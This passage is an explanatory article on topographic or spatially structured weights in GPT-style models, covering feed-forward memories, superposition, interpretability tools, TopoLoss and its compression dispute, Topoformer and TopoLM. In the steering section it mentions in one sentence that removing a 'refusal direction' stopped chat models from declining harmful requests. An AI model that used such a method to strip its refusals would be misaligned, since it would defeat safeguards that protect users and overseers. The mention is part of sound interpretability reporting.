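# Spatially structured weights in GPT-style models as a way to locate and control concepts

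## How a GPT stores concepts, and why their location is hard to read

Spatially structured weights are neural-network weights trained so that a unit's position in its layer indicates what the unit does. In an ordinary GPT-style model, the order of units within a layer is set by chance at the start of training, so position is unrelated to function. A researcher looking for where the model handles French or medical vocabulary can search all of its units and may find some that respond, but these will be scattered across the layer. Methods that give the units a layout aim to make concepts easier to locate, and then to let people inspect or alter a concept by working on one patch of the layer.

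Locating and controlling concepts in a GPT is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the field's goal as understanding those mechanisms well enough to predict a network's behaviour or achieve practical aims, such as more precise control.

### The parts of a GPT block

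A GPT reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, which a stack of blocks then updates. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this running vector as a residual stream. Each block computes an update from the stream and adds it back, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and all the blocks' updates. A last matrix converts this vector into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary.

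Every block contains an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of that token and of each earlier one, then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values using those weights, and an output matrix maps the average back into the residual stream. A block has several heads and sums their outputs.

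The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Its first layer, named c_fc in the code of OpenAI's GPT-2, expands the vector into a larger set of units, typically four times d. Each unit has its own row of incoming weights, its read weights. The dot product of the read weights with the token's vector, passed through a nonlinear function g, is the unit's activation. The second layer, c_proj, holds the write weights, one outgoing vector per unit. If r_u and w_u are the read and write weights of unit u, then, leaving out bias terms:

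FFN(x) = Σ_u g(x · r_u) w_u

A unit's read weights determine when it fires, and its write weights determine what it then adds to the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines a neuron as this pair of vectors.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and much of the interest in them goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They proposed that each unit works like an entry in a lookup table. The read weights are the key, which matches a pattern in the text so far, and the write weights are the value, which favours certain next words. (These keys and values are distinct from the ones in attention, an unlucky overlap of terms.)

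A test of this idea used a 16-layer model with 4,096 units per layer and sampled ten units at random from each layer. For each of the 160 units, graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 training passages that activated it most. They found at least one pattern for every unit and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the passages often ended in the same word, while in the upper layers they shared a topic, such as television shows for one unit in the top layer. The write weights were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the next word that a unit's write weights promoted most matched the actual next word of its strongest passage up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower ten layers, the match rate was close to zero.

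In the same experiments, a layer's output came mostly from combinations of units, so a concept may be hard to find in any single unit. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual unit in it.

Later work has broadly supported the memory account, with qualifications. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) counts the studies since then as strong empirical evidence that feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, store facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports individual units in the first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, that respond to one particular person or thing, even under aliases, misspellings and other languages. It also found candidate units in the six other models it covers, but with weaker causal evidence. *Darkness Visible* (2026) tested a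 late feed-forward layer on 160 fill-in-the-blank factual prompts and found that the layer mostly amplified or corrected a prediction that was already forming, and rarely retrieved a fact. These findings are compatible if the role of feed-forward layers changes with depth, which is also how *Darkness Visible* reconciles its result with earlier ones. The claim that feed-forward layers store facts is therefore too simple a guide to where to look for them.

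### Why a unit's position means nothing

Suppose a feed-forward layer has two units, the residual stream has two numbers, and g sets negative values to zero. Unit 1 has read weights (1, 0) and write weights (0, 3). Unit 2 has read weights (0, 1) and write weights (5, 0). On the input (2, 1), unit 1 has activation 2 and adds (0, 6), while unit 2 has activation 1 and adds (5, 0). The layer's output is (5, 6).

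If the two units swap places and each keeps its read and write weights, the layer adds the same two vectors in the opposite order. The output is still (5, 6), and the outputs for all other inputs are unchanged too. Swapping only the read weights would give a different layer, with output (10, 3). *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the general rule, called permutation symmetry, that reordering a layer's units leaves its function unchanged as long as each unit keeps its read weights, bias and write weights. For a layer of 4,096 units, the number of possible orderings has about 13,000 digits. They all give the same training loss, so ordinary training doesn't favour an ordering that puts the units for French next to each other.

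Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, worked out which rearrangements of this kind a transformer allows. Attention heads can change places too. The residual stream allows even more freedom, since one can rotate the whole space and adjust the surrounding layers so that the model computes the same thing as before. By searching for the right rearrangements, they aligned separately trained GPT-2 models closely enough that one could blend their weights with little loss in performance. Without such an alignment, unit 700 in one model may have nothing in common with unit 700 in the other.

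The feed-forward units can be transformed in fewer ways than the residual stream without changing what the model computes. Theus and colleagues find that with GELU, the smooth nonlinear function that GPT-2 uses, the units can be reordered but not blended. Ferrando and colleagues note that, for the same reason, single feed-forward units are more likely to mean something on their own than single numbers in a space that can be rotated at will. So a unit's weights may well be informative even though its index never is. A designer can also choose any ordering of the units without limiting what the layer can compute. A training penalty that reshapes the weights as well might reduce performance, and only experiments can settle by how much.

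### Several concepts in one unit

Most units appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Sorting them would be enough if they were monosemantic, meaning that each responded to a single concept. The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by overlapping the features. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this is French". Elhage and colleagues developed the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training small networks on artificial data. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was rarely present, networks with two dimensions could represent five of them.

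For example, a model can store three features in two dimensions by spacing their directions evenly around a circle: A points along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). A feature's reading is the dot product of the current vector with that feature's direction, with negative results replaced by zero. If only A is present, A reads as 1, while B and C each give −0.5, which becomes zero. The readings are correct as long as only one feature is present at a time. When features appear together, the readings contain errors called interference. If A and B are both present, each reads as only 0.5. If all three are present, their directions cancel and every reading is zero.

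According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), packing features this way is worthwhile when few features are active on any one input and the model can tolerate small errors. It therefore suits rare features best, while frequent or safety-critical features may need directions that overlap less with others.

The example also shows why editing is difficult. The first of the two numbers changes with all three features, so it is polysemantic. Setting it to zero removes A, but also lowers the reading for B or C, when either is present alone, from 1 to 0.75. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes the general point that when features share directions, modifying one will disturb others.

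It is still an open question how far all this describes large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that polysemantic units do not by themselves prove superposition. A model could have no more features than dimensions and still have polysemantic units, if the features point in directions that don't line up with the units.

Weights are also hard to read directly. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note in the online series Transformer Circuits Thread, reports the effective connection from every input token to every output token in a one-layer transformer. The largest connection from "IN" was to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection seems to be a by-product of squeezing many connections through a narrow residual stream, and other connections usually outweigh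 it. Across the model, removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. The size of a weight is thus a poor guide to its function, even when the weights form an attractive picture.

### Tools for finding features in a finished model

Most interpretability work takes the trained model as it is and looks for features afterwards, with a handful of standard tools.

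A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a text's label, such as "positive review" or "negative review", from a layer's activations, and its accuracy is measured on new texts. A linear probe learns a direction in activation space. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe detects correlation, so it may pick up information that the network never uses. A probe can also find only concepts that somebody thought to label. High accuracy can be easy to achieve. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) found that probes on a few feed-forward units of Google's Gemma-2-2B averaged about 83% accuracy, while the same test on a network with random weights gave about 80%. According to Zhang and colleagues, current practice is to rank candidates with probes and then test them by intervention.

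A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that attempts to undo superposition. It converts each activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and learns a dictionary with one direction per feature. Adding up the active directions approximately rebuilds the original vector. Training balances the error of the rebuilt vector against the amount of activity in the list. SAEs have found many interpretable features, but they are less well regarded than they once were. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. The model then performed only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Ye and colleagues compared SAEs with the plain feed-forward units of five models on SAEBench, a set of tests for interpretability methods. The two scored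 similarly on all eight measures, with SAEs slightly ahead on some and the units slightly ahead on others. This result is encouraging for spatial methods, which arrange the units themselves and would have little to offer if units were very hard to interpret.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. Ferrando and colleagues use the inputs "Paris is in" and "Rome is in" as an example. The researcher saves the output of a feed-forward layer during the Paris run and inserts it at the same place in the Rome run. If the prediction changes from "Italy" to "France", that layer carried the relevant information. Unlike a probe, patching gives causal evidence, measured as the change in the output for each component tested. The computation required grows with the number of components, so Zhang and colleagues recommend a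 quicker screening that uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the output is to each component.

Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher sets a component's activation to zero or to its average over many inputs and records how much performance drops. A large drop suggests that the model needed the component, but a small drop is ambiguous because later components sometimes compensate for the loss. Zeroing can also push the model into states that never occur in normal use, and the drop is then weak evidence of what the component usually does. Sharkey and colleagues add that measures of how faithfully a set of components accounts for a behaviour depend on the kind of intervention.

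Steering changes the text a model generates from a prompt by adding a direction u, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream during the run, or by subtracting it. One way to find u is to average the activations on texts with a property and subtract the average on texts without it. Ferrando and colleagues describe work in which subtracting a sentiment direction was enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment, and other work in which removing a "refusal direction" stopped chat models from declining harmful requests. In their survey of mixed results on SAEs, Ye and colleagues cite a comparison in which steering with SAE features did worse than simple baselines built from activations.

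### Training a model so that location carries meaning

Probes, SAEs and steering vectors all produce directions, which generally involve many units across the whole layer. Patching and ablation can isolate one unit, but in an ordinary GPT we can't use the result to infer anything about the units beside it. The alternative is to train the model so that it is easier to analyse, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls interpretability by design. Sharkey and colleagues list several versions, including sparser activations, sparser weights and networks made of many small "experts". One of their examples, brain-inspired modular training, assigns each unit a place in a geometric space and encourages short connections. They report that many attempts to make activations interpretable through training have performed worse than standard models, and that superposition has tended to return. A spatial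 layout faces the same risk, since a unit can respond to several concepts even when its neighbours respond to similar ones.

Spatial layouts for a GPT's weights are modelled on the brain. Neighbouring cells in the primary visual cortex respond to neighbouring points in the field of view, and in cats and monkeys the edge angle that a cell responds to most strongly also changes gradually from cell to cell. The part of the cortex that handles touch contains a similar map of the body's surface, and regions further along the visual pathway contain patches that respond mainly to faces. A common explanation is that cells that work together need shorter fibres if they lie close together. In the visual cortex of mice, however, cells that respond to different angles are largely intermixed, and Sharkey and colleagues note that single biological neurons, like artificial ones, can respond to several kinds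 of feature. A GPT has no fibres to shorten, so its designer has to encourage a spatial order during training, for instance with TopoLoss, a penalty that makes the weights vary smoothly over a two-dimensional sheet.

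## Smoothing the weights of a GPT over a two-dimensional sheet

TopoLoss is an extra term in the training loss that rewards a network for weights that change little when blurred. Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) introduced it in *TopoNets* for both image and language models, and they call the resulting networks TopoNets. The idea came from synaptic pruning, in which a young brain grows more connections than it needs and later loses many of them. TopoLoss treats abrupt differences between neighbouring units as noise and pushes training towards weights that vary gradually, without removing any connections.

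A simpler way to get an orderly layer is to train the GPT as usual and then sort its units so that similar ones are near each other, which doesn't change the model's outputs. Deb and colleagues call this post-hoc topography. They object that sorting leaves the model's representations unchanged, so it can't make them more compact or efficient. TopoLoss changes the weights during training, which allows a smoother map but could also harm the model.

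### Laying out the units

Deb and colleagues apply the penalty to c_fc, the first feed-forward layer in every block of a language model. They chose this layer because Geva and colleagues had described feed-forward layers as memories. The weights of c_fc are the same for every input, whereas attention patterns vary.

One of the models Deb and colleagues use is GPT-Neo-125M, an open GPT with about 125 million parameters. Its residual stream has 768 numbers and each c_fc layer has 3,072 units, so the layer's weight matrix W has 3,072 rows and 768 columns. They first reshape W into a sheet C of height h, width w and depth d, where h × w is the number of units and d is the number of inputs. They make h and w as nearly equal as they can, because a squarer sheet has a shorter edge, so fewer units lack a full set of neighbours. For 3,072 units, the best fit is 48 by 64.

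Each position on the sheet now holds the 768 read weights of one unit, so the sheet can be viewed as a stack of 768 maps, each 48 by 64. Each map contains every unit's weight for one number in the residual stream. Reshaping only determines which units are neighbours and does not change what the layer computes. Before training, the choice of neighbours is arbitrary.

TopoLoss smooths only the read weights, leaving the biases in c_fc and the write weights in c_proj free. The penalty therefore pushes neighbouring units to fire on the same inputs, but it does not directly constrain what they add to the residual stream. This may be enough for locating a concept, but it could be a weakness for controlling one, since a patch of units that all fire on French text could still have several different effects on the output.

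### Blurring each map and comparing

The second step is to blur every map. The software shrinks a map by a factor of 3 in each direction and then enlarges it to its old size, which wipes out most detail finer than about three units:

Blur(X) = f_up(f_down(X, h/3, w/3), h, w)

A 48-by-64 map shrinks to roughly 16 by 21, as 64 is not a multiple of 3. If C_i is one of the maps and C′_i is its blurred copy, the penalty is the negative of their average cosine similarity over all N = 768 maps:

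L_topo = −(1/N) Σ_i (C_i · C′_i) / (‖C_i‖ ‖C′_i‖)

To get the cosine similarity, treat each map as a long list of numbers, take the dot product of the two lists and divide it by the length of each. The result is 1 when the blurred copy is proportional to the original. Training then minimises

L_total = L_training + τ L_topo

where L_training is the usual next-token loss and τ (tau) sets the strength of the penalty.

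Suppose we simplify the blur on a 3-by-3 map to block averaging, which replaces each of the nine weights with their mean. If the map is flat, with every weight equal to 2, blurring changes nothing and the similarity is 1.

If one weight is 1 and the other eight are 0, the blurred copy has 1/9 everywhere. The dot product of the original and the blurred copy is 1/9, and their lengths are 1 and 1/3, so their similarity is 1/3.

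A checkerboard with five weights of +1 and four of −1 has an even lower similarity, 1/9. Its mean is 1/9, like the spike's, so it has the same blurred copy and the same dot product with that copy, but its length is 3.

With block averaging, the similarity equals the length of the blurred map divided by the length of the original. Averaging nine independent random weights shrinks their typical size by a factor of 3, so a GPT with no spatial order should have a similarity of about 1/3.

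The penalty also breaks the symmetry that made position meaningless. For example, if a row of six units is averaged in blocks of three, the weights 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 score 1. The same weights in the order 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5 have block means of 7/3 and 11/3, and score 0.85. The ordinary training loss is the same for both orders, but TopoLoss penalises the second more.

Because cosine similarity ignores overall size, the model can't lower the penalty just by shrinking its weights, but it can do so by making its units alike. If all 3,072 units had identical read weights, every map would be flat and L_topo would reach its minimum of −1. The layer would be close to useless, since its units would differ only in their biases and write weights. Only the next-token loss prevents this collapse. Deb and colleagues acknowledge that a very high τ could leave a single cluster with little capacity to learn.

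The choice of τ therefore matters a lot. At τ = 1, going from a random layout to a perfectly smooth one lowers the total loss by about 0.67. At τ = 50, raising the average similarity by 0.01 lowers the total loss as much as cutting the next-token loss by 0.5, which would be a large gain for a language model.

The size of the blur also matters, though there is less evidence about its effect. The published experiments use a factor of 3, but the example in the team's software package, murtylab's *TopoLoss*, uses 8. A factor of 8 reduces a 48-by-64 map to 6 by 8 and should favour much broader patches. The package also includes schedules that raise or lower τ during training, so a model could learn freely at first and take on a spatial order later.

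### What smoothing costs

Deb and colleagues trained five GPT-Neo-125M models on Wikipedia, one baseline without the penalty and four with τ = 1, 5, 10 and 50. They also used NanoGPT, a compact implementation of GPT-2, to train a baseline and three models with τ = 0.5, 1 and 50 on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu.

Deb and colleagues scored all nine models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. They show the results only as points on charts, one with an axis from 57.5% to 77.5%. They describe the smoothed GPT-Neo models as comparable to the baseline and the smoothed NanoGPT models as close to it. Another chart plots the NanoGPT models' scores from 1 billion to 10 billion training tokens. Scores dropped a little as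 τ rose, and the gap did not seem to widen with more data.

BLiMP is an odd benchmark for this purpose. It mostly tests grammar, but Deb and colleagues smoothed c_fc because they took it to hold world knowledge. A model could lose many facts and still assign a higher probability to "the cats sleep" than to "the cats sleeps".

Next-token loss is a broader measure. For the GPT-Neo models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, Deb and colleagues plot results that worsen gradually as τ increases from 5. The chart's axis runs from 4.6 to 5.0 and is labelled "perplexity", which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 would be implausibly low for a model this small, so the axis probably shows the loss itself. If so, each increase of 0.1 raises perplexity by about 10%, and the models are modestly worse at predicting text when τ is high.

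The loss in performance is clearer in image models. On ImageNet, a standard test in which the model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, smoothing all 19 convolutional layers inside the blocks of a ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by 7%. Smoothing eight places in the network lowered it by 3%, compared with 5% or 6% (the paper gives both figures) for TDANN, an earlier topographic model with its layout in the same places. At τ = 50 the drop was 25%, a large loss, though smaller than the 41% for LLCNN-G, another earlier model. The language models may have lost less partly because the penalty applies to a smaller share of their parameters. The c_fc layers hold under a quarter of the parameters of GPT-Neo-125M.

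### Smoother maps and fewer dimensions

To check whether the penalty had produced a spatial order, Deb and colleagues ran 100,000 text samples through the GPT-Neo models and recorded the activations of the smoothed layers. For every pair of units in a layer, they computed the distance between the units on the sheet and the correlation between their activations. The smoothness score is the highest value on the curve of correlation against distance minus the lowest.

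If position is irrelevant, correlation doesn't depend on distance and the score is near zero, apart from noise. It is also near zero in a collapsed layer, where every pair correlates equally well. So a high score means that nearby units behave alike and distant ones do not, which is what a map of concepts needs. The charts' axis runs from 0.2, labeled "no topography", to 1.0. Most of the smoothed language models scored higher than Topoformer, an earlier language model with a spatial layout. Units also clustered by how far back in the text they respond to words, with some patches limited to a few words and others covering longer spans.

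Smoothing had a second effect. The layer's activations varied in fewer independent ways, as measured by their effective dimensionality:

D = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

Each eigenvalue λ_i is the amount of variation along one independent direction in the activations. If four directions each have an eigenvalue of 1, then D = 16/4 = 4. If the eigenvalues are 3, 1, 0 and 0, then D = 16/10 = 1.6, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

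Across the language models, D fell as the smoothness score rose, with a correlation of −0.96. The correlation between D and the BLiMP score was only 0.37 and not statistically significant. Deb and colleagues conclude that the spatial order itself lowers the dimensionality, rather than a decline in the model's performance. This is plausible, but the correlation is based on at most nine models. There is also one exception to the trend, since D in GPT-Neo was higher at τ = 1 than in the baseline. The general trend is also close to what the definitions imply, because units that closely match their neighbours add little variation of their own.

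Fewer dimensions could make concepts easier or harder to find. There are fewer distinct patterns to examine, and the units that share a pattern sit together. But if superposition works as Elhage and colleagues described, a model that has to fit the same features into fewer dimensions will overlap them more, so a patch of neighboring units could respond to several concepts.

### Pruning and compression

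Deb and colleagues set the smallest weights in each model to zero, increasing the share of weights removed in steps up to 80%. The TopoNets, whose weights are smoothed, lost less performance than the baselines, both in GPT-Neo and in two sizes of image model. *Beyond topography* (2025) also reports that topographic training makes convolutional networks more robust. Its tests include disturbing the learned weights, and it compares penalties on weights with penalties on activations.

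Zeroing weights leaves the matrix the same size, so Deb and colleagues also tried to shrink it. They reshaped W into the sheet, downsampled it along its height and width, and flattened the smaller sheet into a matrix with fewer rows. The model multiplies the input by this smaller matrix, arranges the results in a grid the size of the smaller sheet, enlarges the grid to 48 by 64, and adds the original biases. The second feed-forward layer needs no change because it still receives 3,072 activations.

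Removing 80% of the weights in the smoothed layers of GPT-Neo-125M cut the model by 19%, from 125.6 million parameters to 102.3 million. Deb and colleagues report that performance held up well, especially at high τ. NanoGPT gave a similar result: after compression, the model trained at τ = 50 clearly outperformed the baseline and the models with smaller τ.

The parameter counts are roughly right. Each c_fc layer has 3,072 × 768 = 2.36 million weights, and GPT-Neo-125M has 12 blocks, so the smoothed layers hold 28.3 million weights. Exactly 80% of that is 22.6 million. To keep a fifth of the units, the software divides each side of the sheet by √5, about 2.24. If it rounds down, a 48-by-64 sheet becomes 21 by 28, which leaves 588 positions and removes 22.9 million weights.

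The NanoGPT models, with layers of the same size, lost this many parameters, going from 124.4 million to 101.5 million. By the published figures, GPT-Neo lost slightly more, 23.3 million. Its published starting figure is probably a little too high, because the standard GPT-Neo-125M has 125.2 million parameters, and 125.2 − 22.9 = 102.3.

The 80% figure applies to layers that hold 23% of the model's parameters, so even deleting those layers entirely would leave more than three-quarters of the parameters.

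Smoothed models survive downsampling because neighbouring units have similar weights. Suppose two neighbours have read weights (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1). On the input (2, 1), their dot products are 2 and 1.9. Downsampling replaces both rows with roughly their average, (0.95, 0.05), which gives 1.95 for each unit. In an ordinary GPT, neighbours are unrelated and could have read weights (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Their dot products are 2 and −1, but the average row, (0, 0.5), gives 0.5 for both. The first unit loses most of its signal, and the second fires when it should be silent.

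Downsampling and enlarging only take weighted sums, so enlarging the outputs of the small matrix gives the same result as enlarging the matrix first. The compressed layer therefore computes what the full layer would compute with blurred weights. Throughout training, TopoLoss pushes the weights toward a blurred copy of themselves, using a factor of 3, which is a stronger blur than the 2.24 needed for 80% compression. Training with a high τ therefore in effect prepares the model for this compression.

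### The dispute over parameter efficiency

The compression result drew most of the attention and criticism. In a discussion of *TopoNets* (January 2025) on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, the original headline was a claim that brain-like structure makes a GPT's weights parameter-efficient. Moderators soon replaced it with the paper's title. Several readers objected to the claim, and someone writing as a member of the research team replied.

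The most common complaint was that the smoothed models do worse than ordinary ones of the same size, and that the paper plays this down. The team member answered that the goal had always been to test an old hypothesis from neuroscience, that spatial order makes the brain more efficient, and never to improve performance. The paper does say to expect a trade-off between spatial order and performance, but it also describes the smoothed GPTs as significantly more parameter-efficient than the baselines. That is a claim about how much performance a model gets from its parameters, so saying that the goal was different doesn't answer the complaint.

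Another reader pointed out that the charts seem to show single training runs, with no statistics for the performance or pruning comparisons. The language models do have only one run for each value of τ. Two runs that differ only in their random seeds (the numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data) will give slightly different results, so a small gap on BLiMP could be due to the seeds alone.

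*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (Ranka, Pandere and D'souza, 2026) trained vision transformers with three seeds per setting, using a variant of the loss that penalises differences between adjacent units. Accuracy had a standard deviation of up to half a percentage point across seeds, so two single runs could easily differ by more than that. The strongest penalty lowered average accuracy from 61.2% to 59.6%, while a penalty ten times weaker did not visibly reduce it. By that standard, the small BLiMP gaps are weak evidence that smoothing either helps or harms performance. The compression result is better supported, since strong smoothing had an advantage in both GPT-Neo and NanoGPT.

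The most serious objection came from one critic, who argued that to show smoothing makes a model parameter-efficient, the compressed model would have to beat an ordinary model trained from scratch at the smaller size. Deb and colleagues did not run this test, though it would not be hard to set up. An ordinary GPT with about 1,830 feed-forward units per block instead of 3,072 would have the same 102 million parameters as the compressed TopoNet. If it did as well, smoothing would have no advantage in size over training a smaller model, which would also take less compute.

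The baseline in the compression experiment is a weak comparison for another reason. Downsampling merges neighboring units, which have nothing in common in an ordinary GPT, so hardly anyone would compress an ordinary model that way. A fairer test would first sort the baseline's units by similarity, since reordering them doesn't change what the layer computes. Another would use a compression method that ignores position, such as zeroing small weights. The TopoNets did better with that method too. This result is better evidence than the downsampling result, although one commenter found it unsurprising because many kinds of constraint during training make a network more tolerant of pruning.

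Some readers also found a saving of 19% unimpressive. The team member replied that the team had smoothed only one kind of layer, and that experiments with much stronger compression were under way and looked promising. The team member described the method, which keeps every n-th column of weights and discards the rest, as deliberately naive. The reply also named lower dimensionality and better interpretability as benefits, and mentioned regions in the GPTs that respond to toxic text.

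The efficiency argument has limited relevance to locating concepts. The compression result shows that neighbouring units in a TopoNet read nearly the same information from the residual stream, which the penalty was meant to achieve, but it doesn't show that a patch corresponds to anything a person would recognise as a concept.

### Larger models

One commenter argued that brain-inspired constraints tend to help small models and hinder large ones, which have enough data to learn their own structure. The experiments don't show whether this is true, because all the language models have about 125 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Deb and colleagues list larger models such as LLaMA, Meta's family of open language models, as future work. They expect no difficulty, since the loss takes two or three lines of code and added 1–2% overhead in their preliminary tests.

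Deb and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune NanoGPT models on Shakespeare and on Python code. LoRA, the usual method for adapting large models, freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, in this case in the attention layers. In the smallest of three LoRA configurations, the loss on Shakespeare fell by 0.36 for the baseline and by 0.40 to 0.42 for the smoothed models. On Python it fell by 0.61 for the baseline and by 0.64 to 0.72 for the smoothed models. They interpret the larger falls as an advantage of TopoLoss, but a model that starts with a higher loss has more room to improve, so the size of the fall doesn't show which model ends up better. The more useful finding is that fine-tuning works while the smoothed c_fc weights stay unchanged. A map of those weights made before fine-tuning would still be accurate, though they would receive somewhat different inputs from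 the changed attention layers.

No language model larger than these appears to have been trained with TopoLoss. The closest equivalent is Topo-Omni, which AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They took the already trained 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, which handles text, sound and video, and fine-tuned it with a spatial penalty. Its layers share one continuous sheet, on which patches selective for faces, speech and language appeared. They report that the model stayed competitive with versions that lacked the penalty. Spatial order is therefore possible in a model more than 20 times the size of GPT-Neo-125M, without training from scratch. But their penalty smooths the units' activations and affects the weights only indirectly, so it remains unknown how much smoothing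 the weights directly would reduce performance at that size.

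## Other ways to give units a position: attention, activations and connection length

Penalising the read weights of c_fc is only one way to make a unit's position matter. Topoformer limits which numbers can interact inside attention. TopoLM keeps the ordinary architecture and penalises activations instead of weights. Brain-inspired modular training penalises long connections more than short ones. These methods put the layout in different parts of the model, which affects what a researcher can hope to find there, and they reduce performance by different amounts.

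### Pooling nearby queries in attention

Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025), in *Topoformer*, laid out the numbers inside an attention head on a square grid. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens collected in tables Q, K and V, one row per token, an ordinary head computes

Attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V W_O

where d_k is the length of a key, softmax is the step that turns scores into weights, and W_O is the output matrix. QKᵀ contains plain dot products, so the first number of a query only ever meets the first number of a key, the second only meets the second, and so on. Reordering the numbers in queries and keys alike leaves every score unchanged, and position again means nothing.

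Topoformer uses this instead:

Attention = softmax(QMKᵀ / √d_k) V W_O,local

M is a fixed matrix of ones and zeros. Its column for a given key number has a one for every query number within a set radius on the grid, so each key number is now multiplied by the sum of the neighbouring query numbers. Binhuraib and colleagues call this spatial querying.

The paper illustrates pooling with three query numbers, adding the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A query of (2, 1, 0) then becomes (3, 1, 2). Against the key (0, 0, 1), ordinary attention gives a score of 0 because the query's third number is 0, while pooled attention gives 2.

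The spatial order comes from the overlap between pools. During training, each query number changes according to the key numbers it is combined with. Neighbouring query numbers are combined with nearly the same key numbers, so they receive similar updates and become alike.

M doesn't necessarily restrict what the head can compute. In the three-number example, M has an inverse, so a model could learn query weights that cancel the pooling exactly. Wide pools are harder to cancel because neighbouring sums become almost identical and the differences between queries get lost. This fits Binhuraib and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell as the radius of the query pools grew. The radius accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

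Spatial querying orders the queries and keys but not the values or the head's output. A second step, spatial reweighting, orders those by making W_O local, so that each output number depends only on values within a set radius. Early experiments showed that the weights of this layer also needed to be large and positive, so Binhuraib and colleagues multiply the usual random starting weights by ten and take their absolute values.

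The signs of the connections determine whether a shared input makes neighbouring outputs correlate positively or negatively. Suppose one output is v₁ + v₂ and the next is v₂ + v₃, where the three values are independent and have equal variance. The outputs have a correlation of 0.5 because both include v₂. If the second output were −v₂ + v₃, the correlation would be −0.5. With random signs, overlapping connections are as likely to make neighbours negatively correlated as positively correlated.

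The first experiments used one-layer models, with 400 numbers on a 20-by-20 grid, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. An ordinary model reached 83% accuracy, one with spatial querying alone reached 81%, and one with both changes reached 75%. Guessing gives about 50%, so the model with both changes lost roughly a quarter of the ordinary model's advantage over chance, though Binhuraib and colleagues describe its score as slightly lower than that of spatial querying alone. The radius of the local output connections had no measurable effect on accuracy, which suggests that tuning it wouldn't recover much of the loss.

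For the larger test, Binhuraib and colleagues trained a 16-layer BERT model for 12 hours on books and Wikipedia. BERT learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, whereas a GPT predicts each word only from the text before it. Neither M nor the local output matrix depends on the direction of reading, so the same changes should be possible in a GPT, but these experiments did not include one.

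Topoformer averaged 75.3 on GLUE, a collection of language tests such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. An ordinary BERT scored 76.9 with one attention head per layer and 78.1 with several. Binhuraib and colleagues use the single-head BERT as the control because Topoformer also has one head per layer. They chose a single head because several heads would have no spatial order among themselves. Topoformer scored 1.6 points below the control, but for someone who would otherwise train a normal model, the relevant gap is the 2.8 points to the multi-head BERT. Nearly half of the 1.6-point gap comes from one test, rating how similar two sentences are in meaning, on which Topoformer scored 75.1 and the control 82.1.

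In the trained Topoformer model, patches that respond to properties such as animacy appeared most clearly in the keys and queries. The feed-forward layers had no spatial layout. Geva and colleagues proposed that these layers hold much of what a model knows. If so, Topoformer maps the part of the model that moves information around, but not the part that likely stores facts.

### Rewarding neighbours for correlated activations

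Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a model much closer to an ordinary GPT. It has 12 blocks, like the smallest GPT-2, but each block has 16 attention heads instead of 12. The residual stream has 784 numbers instead of 768, because 784 units fill a 28-by-28 grid exactly. The model can use every connection, and the spatial order comes entirely from an extra term in the loss.

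The units on TopoLM's sheets are the 784 numbers that each attention part and each feed-forward part produces just before the model adds them to the residual stream, not the wider set inside c_fc. Each block has two sheets, for a total of 24. Rathi and colleagues randomly assign the units to grid positions, separately for each sheet.

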